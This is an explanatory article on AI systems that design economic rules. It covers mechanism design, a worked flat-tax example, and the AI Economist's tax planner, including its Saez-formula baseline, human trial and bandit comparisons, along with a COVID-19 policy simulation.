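# AI Systems That Design Economic Policy and Institutions for People

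## What does it mean for an AI to design economic rules?

Tax schedules, auction formats and central banks' interest-rate rules are all rules that one party sets and other people live under. Economists have traditionally worked out such rules with algebra. A newer line of research gives the job to a machine-learning system, which tries many rules on a model of an economy, records how the people in the model respond, and keeps the rules that score best on a stated measure. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, and some of the latest uses language models. The field is still mainly research. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review written largely at Google DeepMind, describes the field as being at the proof-of-concept stage and its products as not ready for use on real populations.

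### Planner, agents and mechanism

The vocabulary comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have their own goals and private information. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the field to papers that Leonid Hurwicz published between 1960 and 1973. A planner (economists say "social planner" or "principal") chooses the rules. Each agent (a person, a firm or a simulated stand-in for one) then settles on a strategy, a way of choosing actions based on what it observes. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the agents' actions or reports into outcomes such as payments and taxes. The planner judges a mechanism by the outcome after the agents have adjusted to it.

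Auctions show why that last condition matters. Suppose buyers hand in sealed bids and the highest bidder pays what they bid. Each buyer then has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. Tacchetti and colleagues contrast this with an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A buyer's own bid now affects whether they win but not what they pay, so a rational buyer bids what the item is worth to them. The item and the buyers are the same in both auctions, so the difference in bidding comes from the payment rule.

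The planner also needs a social welfare function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for a whole group. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's utility, a number for how well off each person is. The maximin version, also called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person. Other versions use economy-wide statistics. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, trained a system to set taxes in a simulated economy, and one of the scores they gave it was productivity multiplied by equality. Equality is usually calculated from the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income towards 1 when one person has all of it. Researchers choose the formula before training starts.

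Designing economic rules differs from forecasting and from taking part in an economy. A program that predicts next year's inflation does not itself change any rules, and an algorithm that sets a shop's prices is an agent in a market whose rules someone else wrote. Such pricing algorithms can still matter a great deal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

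DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess under the existing rules. Researchers later used it to find out how good play would change under altered rules suggested by the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. An AI planner goes further by searching for the rules too. Novikov says learning systems became both participants and designers in 2023, although Zheng and colleagues had published their tax planner in 2022.

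### How a planner learns

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely, without being shown the right answers. For a planner, an action might be a set of tax rates for the coming year, and the reward is the score from the social welfare function. A simulated worker can learn in the same way, with working or trading as its actions and its own after-tax utility as its reward. The method needs a very large number of trials, so training almost always happens in a simulated economy, where a disastrous tax harms no real people. Researchers usually stop the program from learning further before they put it to use. Rawat warns that these methods are sensitive to small technical settings and can settle on a poor strategy without any visible sign.

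Economists use "policy" to mean something a government sets, such as a subsidy or a tax schedule, while machine-learning researchers use it to mean a learner's way of choosing actions. In the second sense, a simulated worker has a policy as much as the government does. Similarly, economists use "policy evaluation" to mean studying how people respond when a rule changes, while machine-learning researchers use it to mean calculating the reward that a given way of acting will earn. Using "economic rule" for the first sense of "policy" and "strategy" for the second avoids the confusion.

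The planner moves first and the agents respond, which game theorists call a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. Write r for the rule, b(r) for the agents' best response to it, and W for the planner's score. In a leader-follower equilibrium, the planner commits to the rule with the highest W(r, b(r)), and the agents do as well as they can under it. (If several responses are equally good for the agents, the theorist has to assume that they pick either the best or the worst one for the planner.) Being able to commit is an advantage. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small two-player example in which the leader earns 3.5 by announcing a strategy in advance, against 2 when both players choose simultaneously. The paper treats mechanism design as the extreme case, in which the leader chooses the game itself.

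### Two workers and a flat tax

A very small economy is enough to show what the planner has to get right. It has two workers, with skills 1 and 3. A worker who supplies an amount of labour l earns skill × l, and the effort costs them l²/2. The government takes a share t of all income and pays half of the revenue back to each worker. Each of them treats this rebate as given. That would be odd with only two people, but it is a fair description of a country of millions, where one person's effort barely changes the total. A worker's utility is therefore

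(1 − t) × skill × l + rebate − l²/2,

and it is highest when l = (1 − t) × skill.

With no tax, the workers supply 1 and 3 units of labour and earn 1 and 9, for a total income of 10. Their utilities are 0.50 and 4.50.

Suppose the planner wants to make the poorer worker as well off as possible and assumes that both will keep working as before. Average income is 5, so if t rose from 0 to 1, the poorer worker would receive a rebate of 5 and pay 1 in tax. Their utility would be 0.50 + 4t, so the planner picks a tax of 100% and expects them to end up at 4.50. Full redistribution is the standard answer when incomes are fixed. Piketty and Saez (2012), in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation*, credit it to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who derived it in 1897. But at 100% neither worker keeps anything from an hour's work, so both stop working. Income falls to zero, which leaves no money for a rebate,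 and the poorer worker is worse off than with no tax.

A planner who foresees the response puts l = (1 − t) × skill into the calculation first. Incomes become (1 − t) and 9(1 − t), and the rebate becomes 5t(1 − t). The poorer worker's utility is then

(1 − t)²/2 + 5t(1 − t).

Its slope is 4 − 9t, which reaches zero at t = 4/9, or about 44%.

| Tax rate | Labour supplied | Total income | Poorer worker's utility | Richer worker's utility | Gini after tax |
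|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 and 3 | 10 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.40 |
| 100%, as the first planner expects | 1 and 3 | 10 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100%, what happens | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 44% | 0.56 and 1.67 | 5.6 | 1.39 | 2.62 | 0.22 |

The slope 4 − 9t is the sum of 4(1 − t) and −5t. The first piece is the poorer worker's gain from a slightly higher tax if nobody changes how much they work. The second is the rebate that worker loses because people work less. The first planner used only the first piece, which is positive at every rate below 100%. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that a leader who improves a rule by small steps must include a term in the slope for the change in the follower's behaviour, and that a player who leaves this term out is playing a different game. If the planner and the workers in this example chose at the same time, the only stable outcome would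 be a 100% tax with nobody working.

The same answer comes out of a formula in Piketty and Saez for the flat tax that a person with income z would like best:

t = (1 − z/Z) / (1 − z/Z + e).

Z is average income, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly total income changes when the share people keep after tax changes. Here the poorer worker earns a fifth of the average and the elasticity is 1, so the formula gives 0.8/1.8, which is 4/9 again. The best rate depends heavily on e, and for the same worker an elasticity of 0.25 would raise it to 76%.

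The choice of social welfare function matters just as much. A utilitarian planner in this economy would set no tax. An extra unit of money is worth the same to both workers, so redistribution adds nothing to total utility, while the lost work reduces it. (Utilitarians usually favour redistribution because they assume that money matters less to people who have more of it.) A planner who multiplies total income by equality would choose 37.5%, if equality is defined as one minus twice the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is doubled because it cannot exceed 0.5 with two people. The same two workers would therefore face a tax of 0%, 37.5% or 44%, depending on which formula someone chose beforehand.

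A planner who could see skill directly would do better than any of these. The planner could charge the skilled worker a fixed 2 units and give them to the other. Because a fixed charge does not reduce the pay for an extra hour, both would work as much as before, total income would stay at 10, and each would have a utility of 2.50. The standard theory rules this out by assuming that the planner observes only pre-tax earnings and that workers differ in their wages but not in their preferences. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, attribute this classical framework to the economist James Mirrlees. Piketty and Saez doubt that missing information fully explains why governments don't tax this way. Governments could tax many traits correlated with earning power but use hardly any, which suggests that ideas of fairness also matter.

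### Why economists turned to computation

The two-worker economy can be solved with a few lines of algebra because each worker makes a single decision and never deals with the other. When either of those conditions changes, few formulas are available. In 1971, Mirrlees solved the general problem of taxing income in a single period, but according to Zheng and colleagues, attempts to extend the theory over time have produced concrete results only for two-period economies, and the models leave out trade between people. Similarly, in 1981 the economist Roger Myerson found the revenue-maximising way to auction one item, but Tacchetti and colleagues report that the case of two items and two bidders is still only partly solved.

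Data and experiments only partly fill the gap. Past records contain no information about an untried tax, and the patterns in them may shift once the rules change, an objection economists call the Lucas critique. Testing tax systems on a real population is seldom possible, and Zheng and colleagues point out that it also raises ethical questions.

Simulation was the obvious alternative, and economists had for years used agent-based models, which simulate many people or firms on a computer. In most of these models, a researcher writes the agents' behaviour by hand. This makes a new tax hard to study, because the agents can't find new responses to it. Reinforcement learning lets the agents learn their own responses and lets the planner search far more rules than a person could list.

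This has drawbacks. Piketty and Saez argue that a useful tax proposal should rest on effects that matter in practice, survive changes in the modelling assumptions, and be fairly easy to explain in public. They therefore prefer simple taxes, but a rule that exists only inside a large neural network may be very hard to explain. A learned rule is also no better than the simulator in which it was learned. Zheng and colleagues write that the conclusions from their simulated economy are not meant for the real world.

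In the experiments closest to public policy, AI systems set three kinds of rules. The AI Economist, built by Zheng and colleagues, sets income taxes. Democratic AI, which was trained to win votes, redistributes a common fund among the players who paid into it. Other systems set a central bank's interest rate. The rules apply sometimes to simulated agents, which may learn for themselves or follow fixed equations, and sometimes to people playing for real money.

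## How did the AI Economist learn a tax schedule, and what did it find?

The AI Economist is a neural network that learns to set income tax rates in a simulated economy while the workers in it are also learning. Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce first described it in a 2020 preprint and published the main account in 2022, with more test worlds and a tougher comparison. Rawat calls it the "conceptual anchor" for research in which a planner and the people under it learn together.

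### An economy of wood, stone and houses

The main test economy is a game called Gather-Trade-Build. Four workers move around a 25-by-25 grid, or ten around a 40-by-40 grid. Wood and stone appear on certain squares, and workers collect them by stepping there. A worker can use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, which earns 10 to 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. In the 2020 version, the four workers earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. These coins come from outside the game and represent what a wider economy would pay.

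Each worker can post offers to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone for 0 to 10 coins, and a trade goes through when a buyer offers at least the seller's asking price. Location matters as well as skill, because workers can't cross water or other people's houses. On one of the two maps, water cuts the grid in half and only the top half has wood, so anyone who starts at the bottom has to buy wood.

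A game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The cut-offs follow the US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000, so the lowest bracket ends at 9.7 coins and the highest begins at 510.3. Each rate can be any multiple of 5% from 0% to 100%, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. All workers face the same schedule, and at the end of the year the government shares the revenue equally among them. The planner observes market prices and what each worker owns and earns, but, as in the standard theory of income tax, it does not observe skill.

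Each worker tries to maximise

u = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is the number of coins the worker has accumulated after tax and L is the total labour the worker has done. The constant η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value, and Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.23. An extra coin then adds about 0.35 to the utility of a worker with 100 coins, but only 0.20 to that of a worker with 1,000. Building a house costs 2.1 units of labour, a move costs 0.21 and a trade 0.05.

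An example with these numbers shows how a tax discourages work. Suppose the most skilled worker already has 1,000 coins. The 22.2 coins from building another house would add about 4.5 to that worker's utility with no tax, but about 2.3 at a marginal rate of 50%, ignoring the worker's share of the tax revenue. The labor of building lowers utility by 2.1, and the worker still has to find or buy the materials, so the house is probably no longer worth building.

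Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two social welfare functions. One is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income, so a worker with a quarter of another's income counts four times as much. They call this utilitarian, although it does not count everyone equally. The other is productivity (total income) multiplied by equality, where

equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini

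for N workers. With two workers, this is the "one minus twice the Gini coefficient" of the earlier example. The product leaves out labour altogether. A schedule that got people to work much harder for slightly more coins could therefore score well even if it made them worse off by their own measure.

### Training the workers and the planner together

All the workers share one network, but they act differently because their skills and positions differ. For each worker, the network takes in the nearby squares, the worker's skill and possessions, the state of the market and the current tax rates. It produces a probability for each of 50 possible actions, most of them trade offers. At each step, a worker's reward is the change in that worker's utility, and the planner's reward is the change in social welfare. The researchers ran 30 copies of the game in parallel and updated the workers' and planner's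 networks every 200 steps.

Learning is difficult because the workers and the planner each keep changing their behavior while the other is learning from it. Workers who have learned how hard to work at a 20% tax rate may then face a 60% rate, at which their old habits no longer work well. The planner may try a good schedule and get a poor score because the workers have not yet adjusted to it. Both sides also try random actions to learn, which adds noise to what the other side observes.

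A more serious danger arises early in training, when untrained workers mostly wander about, which uses labour without earning coins. If high taxes then take most of what they do earn, the network can learn that doing nothing is best. Once nobody works, every schedule raises no revenue, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

Zheng and colleagues avoided this by introducing the costs of economic life gradually:

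1. For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes. Labour costs little to begin with, and its cost rises to the full amount as the workers learn to gather, trade and build.
2. Taxes then begin, but no bracket can have a rate above 10%. This ceiling rises to 100% over the next 27 million steps.
3. While the ceiling is rising, the planner sets rates largely at random. The workers can see the rates, so they learn how to respond to many different schedules.
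4. The pressure towards randomness fades over the first 50 million steps with taxes. The planner begins to choose its rates in earnest after about 30 million, and both sides keep learning until they have completed a billion.

The random rates come from a technique called entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the planner chose each of the 21 possible rates for a bracket equally often, the entropy would be log 21, or about 3.0. If it always chose the same rate, the entropy would be zero. During training, the planner's objective includes a bonus proportional to the entropy of its choices. A large bonus rewards the planner for varying the rates, and as the bonus shrinks, its choices depend more on the social welfare score.

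The planner's score fell as the researchers introduced random taxes, then rose unevenly and ended above the scores of the alternatives. When the researchers reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because the workers were still making poor decisions, which made its scores misleading.

Successful training doesn't prove that the planner found the best possible schedule. The workers were only close to their best responses, because they and the planner were changing at the same time. Rawat points out that Zheng and colleagues do not say which equilibrium their training is supposed to reach.

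### The formula the planner had to beat

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with no tax, a version of the 2018 US federal schedule with rates rising from 10% to 37%, and a formula from Saez (2000). Saez derived the formula in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates* by working out what happens when a government changes one small part of its tax schedule.

Suppose the government slightly raises the marginal rate in a narrow band of incomes around z. People who earn more than this pay a little more tax, but the rate on their next coin is the same as before, so they have no new reason to work less. (In the full version of the theory they may work somewhat more, because the tax has made them poorer.) People inside the band do keep less of their next coin. They earn less, and the government loses the tax on the income they no longer earn. At the best rate, the gain from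 the people above the band equals the loss inside it:

(1 − G) × (1 − F) = e × z × f × τ / (1 − τ).

On the left, 1 − F is the share of people who earn more than z, and G is the value the government places on a coin held by those people relative to a coin of public revenue. If the government cares little about extra money for the rich, G is close to zero and almost all of the revenue counts as a gain. On the right, τ is the marginal rate, f is the density of people earning about z, and e is the elasticity of their income. The fraction appears because the government loses a share τ of every coin people no longer earn, and because a one-point rise in the tax cuts what people keep of each extra coin by a larger proportion when they already keep little of it.

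Writing a for z × f / (1 − F) and solving for the tax rate gives the Saez formula:

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

The quantity a is high where many people earn about z and few earn more. A high marginal rate there would discourage many people from earning more while collecting extra revenue from few. The formula therefore sets high rates where few people earn about z and many earn more.

Saez found that the parameter a was about 2 for high wages in US tax data from 1992 and 1993. A government that gave no weight to extra money for top earners would then set their rate at 1/(1 + 2e). That rate is 67% if the elasticity e is 0.25, an estimate Saez cites for gross income, and 50% if it is 0.5.

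In Gather-Trade-Build, the formula produces a regressive schedule, in which marginal rates fall as income rises, because the game caps skill and so nobody earns vastly more than everyone else. In the US tax data, by contrast, people with wages above any high threshold earned about twice that threshold on average, even at $30 million, and Saez expected the best marginal rates to rise between $80,000 and $200,000. The main baseline for the planner in the game therefore had a shape that economists using the same formula would probably not recommend for the United States.

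### A test with a known answer

Before turning to the game, Zheng and colleagues tested their method in a simpler economy, where the assumptions behind the formula hold. Each of 100 workers chooses only how many hours to work, and that choice doesn't affect anyone else's wage. Hourly wages run from 1.24 to 159.1. A worker's utility is income after tax minus 0.0005 × l^3.5, where l is hours worked. With no tax, the lowest-paid worker would maximize utility by working about 14 hours, and the highest-paid by working about 96. The exponent makes the elasticity 1/(3.5 − 1) = 0.4 for every worker.

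The trained planner arrived at nearly the same tax schedule as the Saez formula, and the difference in social welfare was not statistically significant. Both did much better than no tax or the US schedule. The match with the Saez formula is good evidence that the training procedure can find the right answer in a simple economy, but weaker evidence about Gather-Trade-Build, which has no known answer to check against.

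### What the planner found

In Gather-Trade-Build the planner beat the Saez formula on both social welfare functions. These are the gains on the map with four connected quarters:

| Number of workers | Income-weighted utility | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 8% | more than 12% |
| 10 | more than 2% | more than 8.6% |

Zheng and colleagues ran each of these experiments ten times from different random starting points. They also tried four ten-worker versions of the divided map, changing which workers started in the half with wood. The planner had the highest average score in every case. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except one, against the US schedule on equality times productivity.

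The left-hand column is the fairer comparison because the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, which is close to the first objective but not the second. On the second objective, equality times productivity, even the US schedule often beat the formula, especially with ten workers. On the first, the planner's lead shrank from 8% with four workers to 2% with ten.

The 2020 preprint reported a larger gain, of 16% in equality times productivity with four workers. In that version, Zheng and colleagues estimated the Saez formula's elasticity from the workers' incomes. For the 2022 paper, they searched for the elasticity that made the formula perform best. That probably explains some of the difference, although they also changed other parts of the experiment.

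With four workers, the planner set its highest average tax rates on income between about 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510, so the schedule was neither progressive nor regressive. The most skilled worker transferred 46% more to the others than under the alternatives, and equality was at least 9% higher. Incomes in the top bracket became 92% less common, while incomes between 204 and 510 coins became at least 64% more common.

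Training in the same setting from a different random start usually led to a similar schedule. Zheng and colleagues calculated a distance between each pair of schedules. The median distance was 0.15 for runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings, so the schedule depended more on the setting than on the random start.

The schedules differed greatly between worlds, however. On the divided map, the planner taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84 when the two most skilled workers started in the half with wood, and at higher rates when they started in the other half. Zheng and colleagues say they can't intuitively explain the schedules, and they take the variation as a sign that the method adapts well. The variation also means that we can learn little about a real country from the particular rates, since moving two simulated workers across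 a river reversed part of the schedule.

Rawat judges the findings "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of the schedules depends on the social welfare function and on the assumption that people can respond to a tax only in the ways the game allows.

### Specialisation and trade

The workers took up different jobs without being programmed to. The less skilled became gatherers, who collected and sold wood and stone. The most skilled became builders, who bought much of the material they used. In one typical game without taxes from the 2020 preprint, the two least skilled workers gathered and sold throughout, while the third built several houses early on and then switched to selling.

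For example, suppose wood and stone sell for 5 coins each. The least skilled worker can sell one of each for 10 coins or use them to build a house worth 11.3. Building brings in only 1.3 coins more and takes 2.1 units of labour, so selling is better. The most skilled worker can buy the same materials for 10 coins and build a house worth 22.2.

The workers' specialisation shows that the network learned sensible behaviour, but an economist would have predicted it from the rules, because the researchers gave the workers different skills and a market to trade in. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless present it as support for the game's realism, since real workers specialise too.

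Because workers trade, a tax on one can also reduce the income of another. In the four-worker game, the marginal rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins directly affected only the most skilled worker. When this rate rose, that worker bought less wood and stone. Prices and sales fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although their own incomes were far below the bracket. The Saez formula has no term for this effect because its derivation treats each person's response to a tax as separate from everyone else's.

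The planner could take such effects into account without anyone describing them to it, because they affected its score. In the 2020 preprint, the most skilled worker under the Saez rates gathered more material personally and bought less from the others, which reduced both total output and the gatherers' income. Under the planner's rates, that worker bought more, so money reached the poorer workers through the market as well as through the tax system. In the 2022 experiments, the less skilled workers earned 9% more from trade under the planner's rates than under the alternatives.

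### Two values for one elasticity

To use the Saez formula, a government needs to know the elasticity. Zheng and colleagues measured it in the four-worker game much as an economist might. They trained workers under a range of flat taxes, recorded total income Z under each tax rate τ, and fitted the line

log Z = e × log(1 − τ) + constant.

The slope gave an elasticity of about 0.87, meaning that a 1% cut in the share of income people keep reduces total income by about 0.87%. But when the researchers tried many elasticities in the Saez formula and retrained the workers under each resulting tax schedule, an elasticity of about 3 gave the highest social welfare.

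In the simple case where a is 2 and G is zero, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a top rate of 36%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 14%. Both elasticities are far above those for real-world incomes. Saez thought the long-run elasticity for high earners was unlikely to be above 0.5.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the effects that workers have on one another. This is plausible, but the measured elasticity already includes some of those effects, since it comes from total income after everyone has adjusted. However, a single elasticity can't capture how a tax on one bracket lowers incomes in another. Using a higher value than the measured one lowers tax rates generally, which may roughly account for this harm. Other differences between the game and the formula could also contribute to the gap. For example, workers in the game can move income between years, while the formula assumes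 they make a single decision.

The search gave the formula an advantage that no real government could have, because a finance ministry can't try a dozen elasticities on its population and keep the one that works best. The formula did worse with the measured elasticity, so the planner's lead over a more realistic use of the formula would have been larger than the figures in the table. Zheng and colleagues claim that their approach avoids the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt to each new tax schedule.

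### Tax gaming

The high-earning workers also learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, which Zheng and colleagues call tax gaming. This differs from tax evasion because the workers only choose when to earn their income and can't hide any of it from the planner.

Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 each year, 100 in total. A worker who earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second pays 50 on the first 100 and 10 on the rest, 60 in total. Both earn 200 coins, but the second pays 40 less in tax by earning them all in one year.

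Bunching income saves tax because the marginal rate falls as income rises. If the two rates were swapped, the steady worker would pay 20 over the two years and the worker who bunched income would pay 60. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues saw gaming in the game under the Saez schedule and the AI planner's, which both tax some high incomes at lower rates than middle incomes, but not under the US schedule, where rates only rise.

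The planner's own schedule made this gaming possible, because a worker could use a good year to push income past the heavily taxed range, which ended at about 160 coins, and into the lightly taxed range above it. The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected more than any of the alternatives, and its lead in social welfare already includes the effects of gaming.

This kind of avoidance is probably easier in the game than it would be for most people. A worker's utility depends on the coins and labour accumulated so far, and nobody in the game has to buy food or pay rent, so a year with no income does almost no harm if the next one makes up for it. Most employees can't shift their pay from one year to the next, though some business owners can.

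## How well do the AI Economist's results hold up?

### The trial with human players

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tried one of their planner's tax schedules on people playing for money. They described the experiment in the preprint but left it out of the 2022 paper.

The players were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Groups of four played the house-building game four times, for five minutes each. They played once each with no tax, the US schedule, the Saez formula and the planner's schedule, in random order. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that rose with their utility in the game. Players earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

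Zheng and colleagues had to simplify the game. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. Walking and gathering no longer required labour, and building required 50% more to make up for it. The screen also showed how many more houses a player could profitably build in the current tax year.

For the tests with people, the researchers fixed the tax rates in advance and did not retrain the planner. They named the planner's schedule "Camelback" for its shape, with high rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins. People produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided all the income cut-offs by three to keep every bracket in use.

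They ran the experiment in two batches:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 57 |
| Games played | 57 | 68 |
| Games excluded | 6 | 8 |
| Measure reported | Equality × productivity | Utility, weighted towards players with fewer coins |
| Planner's schedule against the Saez formula | About equal | Significantly better |
| Against the US schedule | About equal | Significantly better |
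| Against no tax | Significantly better | Significantly better |

In the preprint's simulations, the planner beat the Saez formula by 16% on equality times productivity, a lead that disappeared when people played. Its win on weighted utility is more encouraging, but it comes from a different set of games, so the two results don't confirm each other.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than you might expect from the number of participants. In the first batch, the researchers compared scores player by player, although all four players in a game share the same score for equality times productivity. In the second, they compared whole groups, which is sounder, but the 68 games came from only 17 groups playing four games each. They also excluded every game that produced less than 1,000 coins, because lost connections and idle players had spoiled some of them. A tax that discourages work also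 lowers production, so this filter could have hidden some of the harm a bad tax schedule does.

The lack of a market in the human game may matter most, because part of the planner's advantage in the simulations came through trade. Some human players also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

The on-screen count of profitable houses also made the test easier, because players didn't have to work out the effect of the tax themselves. Even with this help, people often earned lower utility than the simulated workers. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?*, an early outside assessment, took this as a sign that the simulated workers were too rational to stand in for people.

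Tacchetti and colleagues later called the human results "somewhat equivocal". One of them, David Parkes, also co-wrote the AI Economist papers. The trial shows that a schedule learned entirely in simulation doesn't necessarily fail when it is first tried with people, but not that the schedule is better than the formula.

### Does the planner need to observe the economy?

The AI Economist's planner observes market prices and what each worker owns before it sets the next year's tax rates. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether this information helps. They replaced all of the planner's observations with a fixed list of ones and retrained the otherwise unchanged network in Gather-Trade-Build. The planner performed as well as before, so they concluded that a fixed tax schedule is enough in this game.

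This test used only three random starting points, which is probably enough to rule out a large loss but not a difference of a few per cent. The planner's network also has a memory, so even without observations it could in principle learn to set one rate in the first year and another in the fifth. The test therefore shows that the rates need not respond to events in the economy, which is slightly weaker than showing that they need not change.

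The planner still outperforms the Saez formula, but this finding changes the likely explanation. The 2020 preprint emphasized that the planner could change its rates from year to year. If a planner that observes nothing does equally well, the gain must come from finding a good set of seven rates for that particular world. A simpler method could search for those rates directly, without training a neural network with thousands of weights.

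This helps anyone who wants an explainable tax, because a government could publish a fixed schedule and people could plan around it. A planner that responds to events might still do better than a fixed schedule in a more varied economy, with recessions or changing skills, and Gasztowtt and colleagues say that researchers need more complex simulations to find out.

### A comparison with simple trial and error

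If the planner only needs to find a fixed rule, a much simpler method might be enough. Gasztowtt and colleagues tried several bandit methods, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown average payouts must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. For a planner, each machine is a complete economic rule, and its payout is the social welfare score after people have adjusted to the rule. A bandit method keeps a running average of each rule's score and needs no neural network.

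The simplest version is called ε-greedy. Suppose three tax rates have average scores of 40, 44 and 47 so far, and ε is 0.1. The program picks the third rate nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks one of the three at random. Another version, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each rate's average. The bonus is larger for rates the program has seldom tried, so it keeps trying them until there is fairly strong evidence that they are worse.

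The researchers compared these methods with the AI Economist in three other games:

- In Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. The planner sets three tax rates, which depend on how many apples an agent has recently picked.
- In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. The planner sets payments for picking, cleaning and everything else.
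- In Escape Room, two of five agents must pull a lever, at a cost to themselves, so that the others can leave and collect a reward. The planner sets five payments, one for each place an agent can go.

These are the planner's average final scores over ten runs, with the number of game steps each method needed to settle:

| Game | AI Economist | ε-greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 44.7 (984,000 steps) | 44.0 (587,000) | 47.5 (1,574,000) |
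| Clean Up | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 38.2 (2,003,000) | 25.9 (did not settle) |
| Escape Room | 23.5 (5,050) | 24.0 (4,840) | 26.4 (4,301) |

In Harvest and Escape Room, the bandit method ε-greedy matched the AI Economist, and in Harvest it needed far fewer steps. UCB, another bandit method, scored higher than both in each game. Gasztowtt and colleagues had an interest in promoting their own planner, which uses a language model, but they did not invent the bandit methods and used them only as a baseline.

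The AI Economist won clearly in Clean Up, and the reason matters for taxes. Agents there behave sensibly only if the payment for "everything else" is close to zero. The AI Economist chooses each payment separately, so it could learn this once and then adjust the other two. A bandit treats every combination of payments as a separate option, so it has to learn this many times.

This problem grows quickly with the number of rates. The 1.8 billion possible schedules in Gather-Trade-Build are far too many to try one by one. Allowing only 0%, 50% and 100% in each of the seven brackets would cut the number to 2,187, but might exclude the best one. The bandit results are therefore good evidence against using the AI Economist where a planner has only a few numbers to set, but weaker evidence about its original task of setting seven rates.

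### How high were the taxes?

Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept the AI Economist's tax schedule. They describe marginal rates above 50% at every level of income and up to 80% on lower incomes.

Tacchetti and colleagues' description is wrong as a general account of the AI Economist's taxes. In Zheng and colleagues' main four-worker game, the highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins. The planner also raised the rate on the first 9 coins during training, but it kept rates low elsewhere. In the 2020 preprint, it taxed income above 510 coins at a higher rate than either the US schedule or the Saez formula did. Tacchetti and colleagues may have had one particular setting in mind, since Zheng and colleagues trained planners in 12 combinations of map, workers and objective.

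Poorer workers can gain overall even when low incomes face high marginal rates, because the government in the game returns all the revenue in equal shares. Suppose the tax is 80% on the first 50 coins and 50% above that, and two workers earn 20 and 200 coins. They pay 16 and 115 coins and each receive 65.5 back, so the poorer worker ends up with 69.5 coins and the richer one with 150.5. The drawback is that the 80% rate gives the poorer worker little reason to earn more.

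The objective can also change the tax schedule, but in the open map this depended on the number of workers. With four workers, the planner learned similar taxes whether Zheng and colleagues scored it on weighted utility or on equality times productivity. With ten, the two objectives produced different rate patterns on incomes between 9 and 160 coins, and taxes were lower overall under equality times productivity. Results from four workers may therefore hide how a choice between values affects taxes in a larger population. The planner's lead over the formula also shrank with ten workers, so neither the rates nor the gains may carry over to millions of people.

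### A version fitted to the pandemic

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) replaced the invented economy with a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, based on real data. The planner is the federal government, which chooses a daily payment of $0 to $55 per person. The agents are the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and each sets the strictness of its public health restrictions on a ten-level scale.

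In each state, a standard model of an epidemic moves people between groups: susceptible, infected, recovered (which includes deaths) and vaccinated. The rate at which the disease spreads depends on how strict the state was 29 days earlier:

transmission rate = a + b × strictness.

Trott and colleagues estimated a and b for each state from recorded deaths and restrictions. They also estimated a similar relationship between changes in restrictions and unemployment, and set output per worker to match US output in 2019. They fitted the model to data up to November 2020 and tested it on data from January to April 2021. In the test period, it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment but only 35% of the variation in deaths.

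Each government's score is a weighted average of an economic index and a health index based on deaths. For the main comparison, Trott and colleagues chose the weights under which the real restrictions scored best. Federal payments make it easier for a state to bear unemployment, so the planner can use them to encourage stricter rules.

The trained system imposed stricter initial restrictions than the real ones and relaxed them sooner. In the simulation, this led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real decisions, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments did better. The planner spent $35 billion on direct payments, compared with $630 billion in reality.

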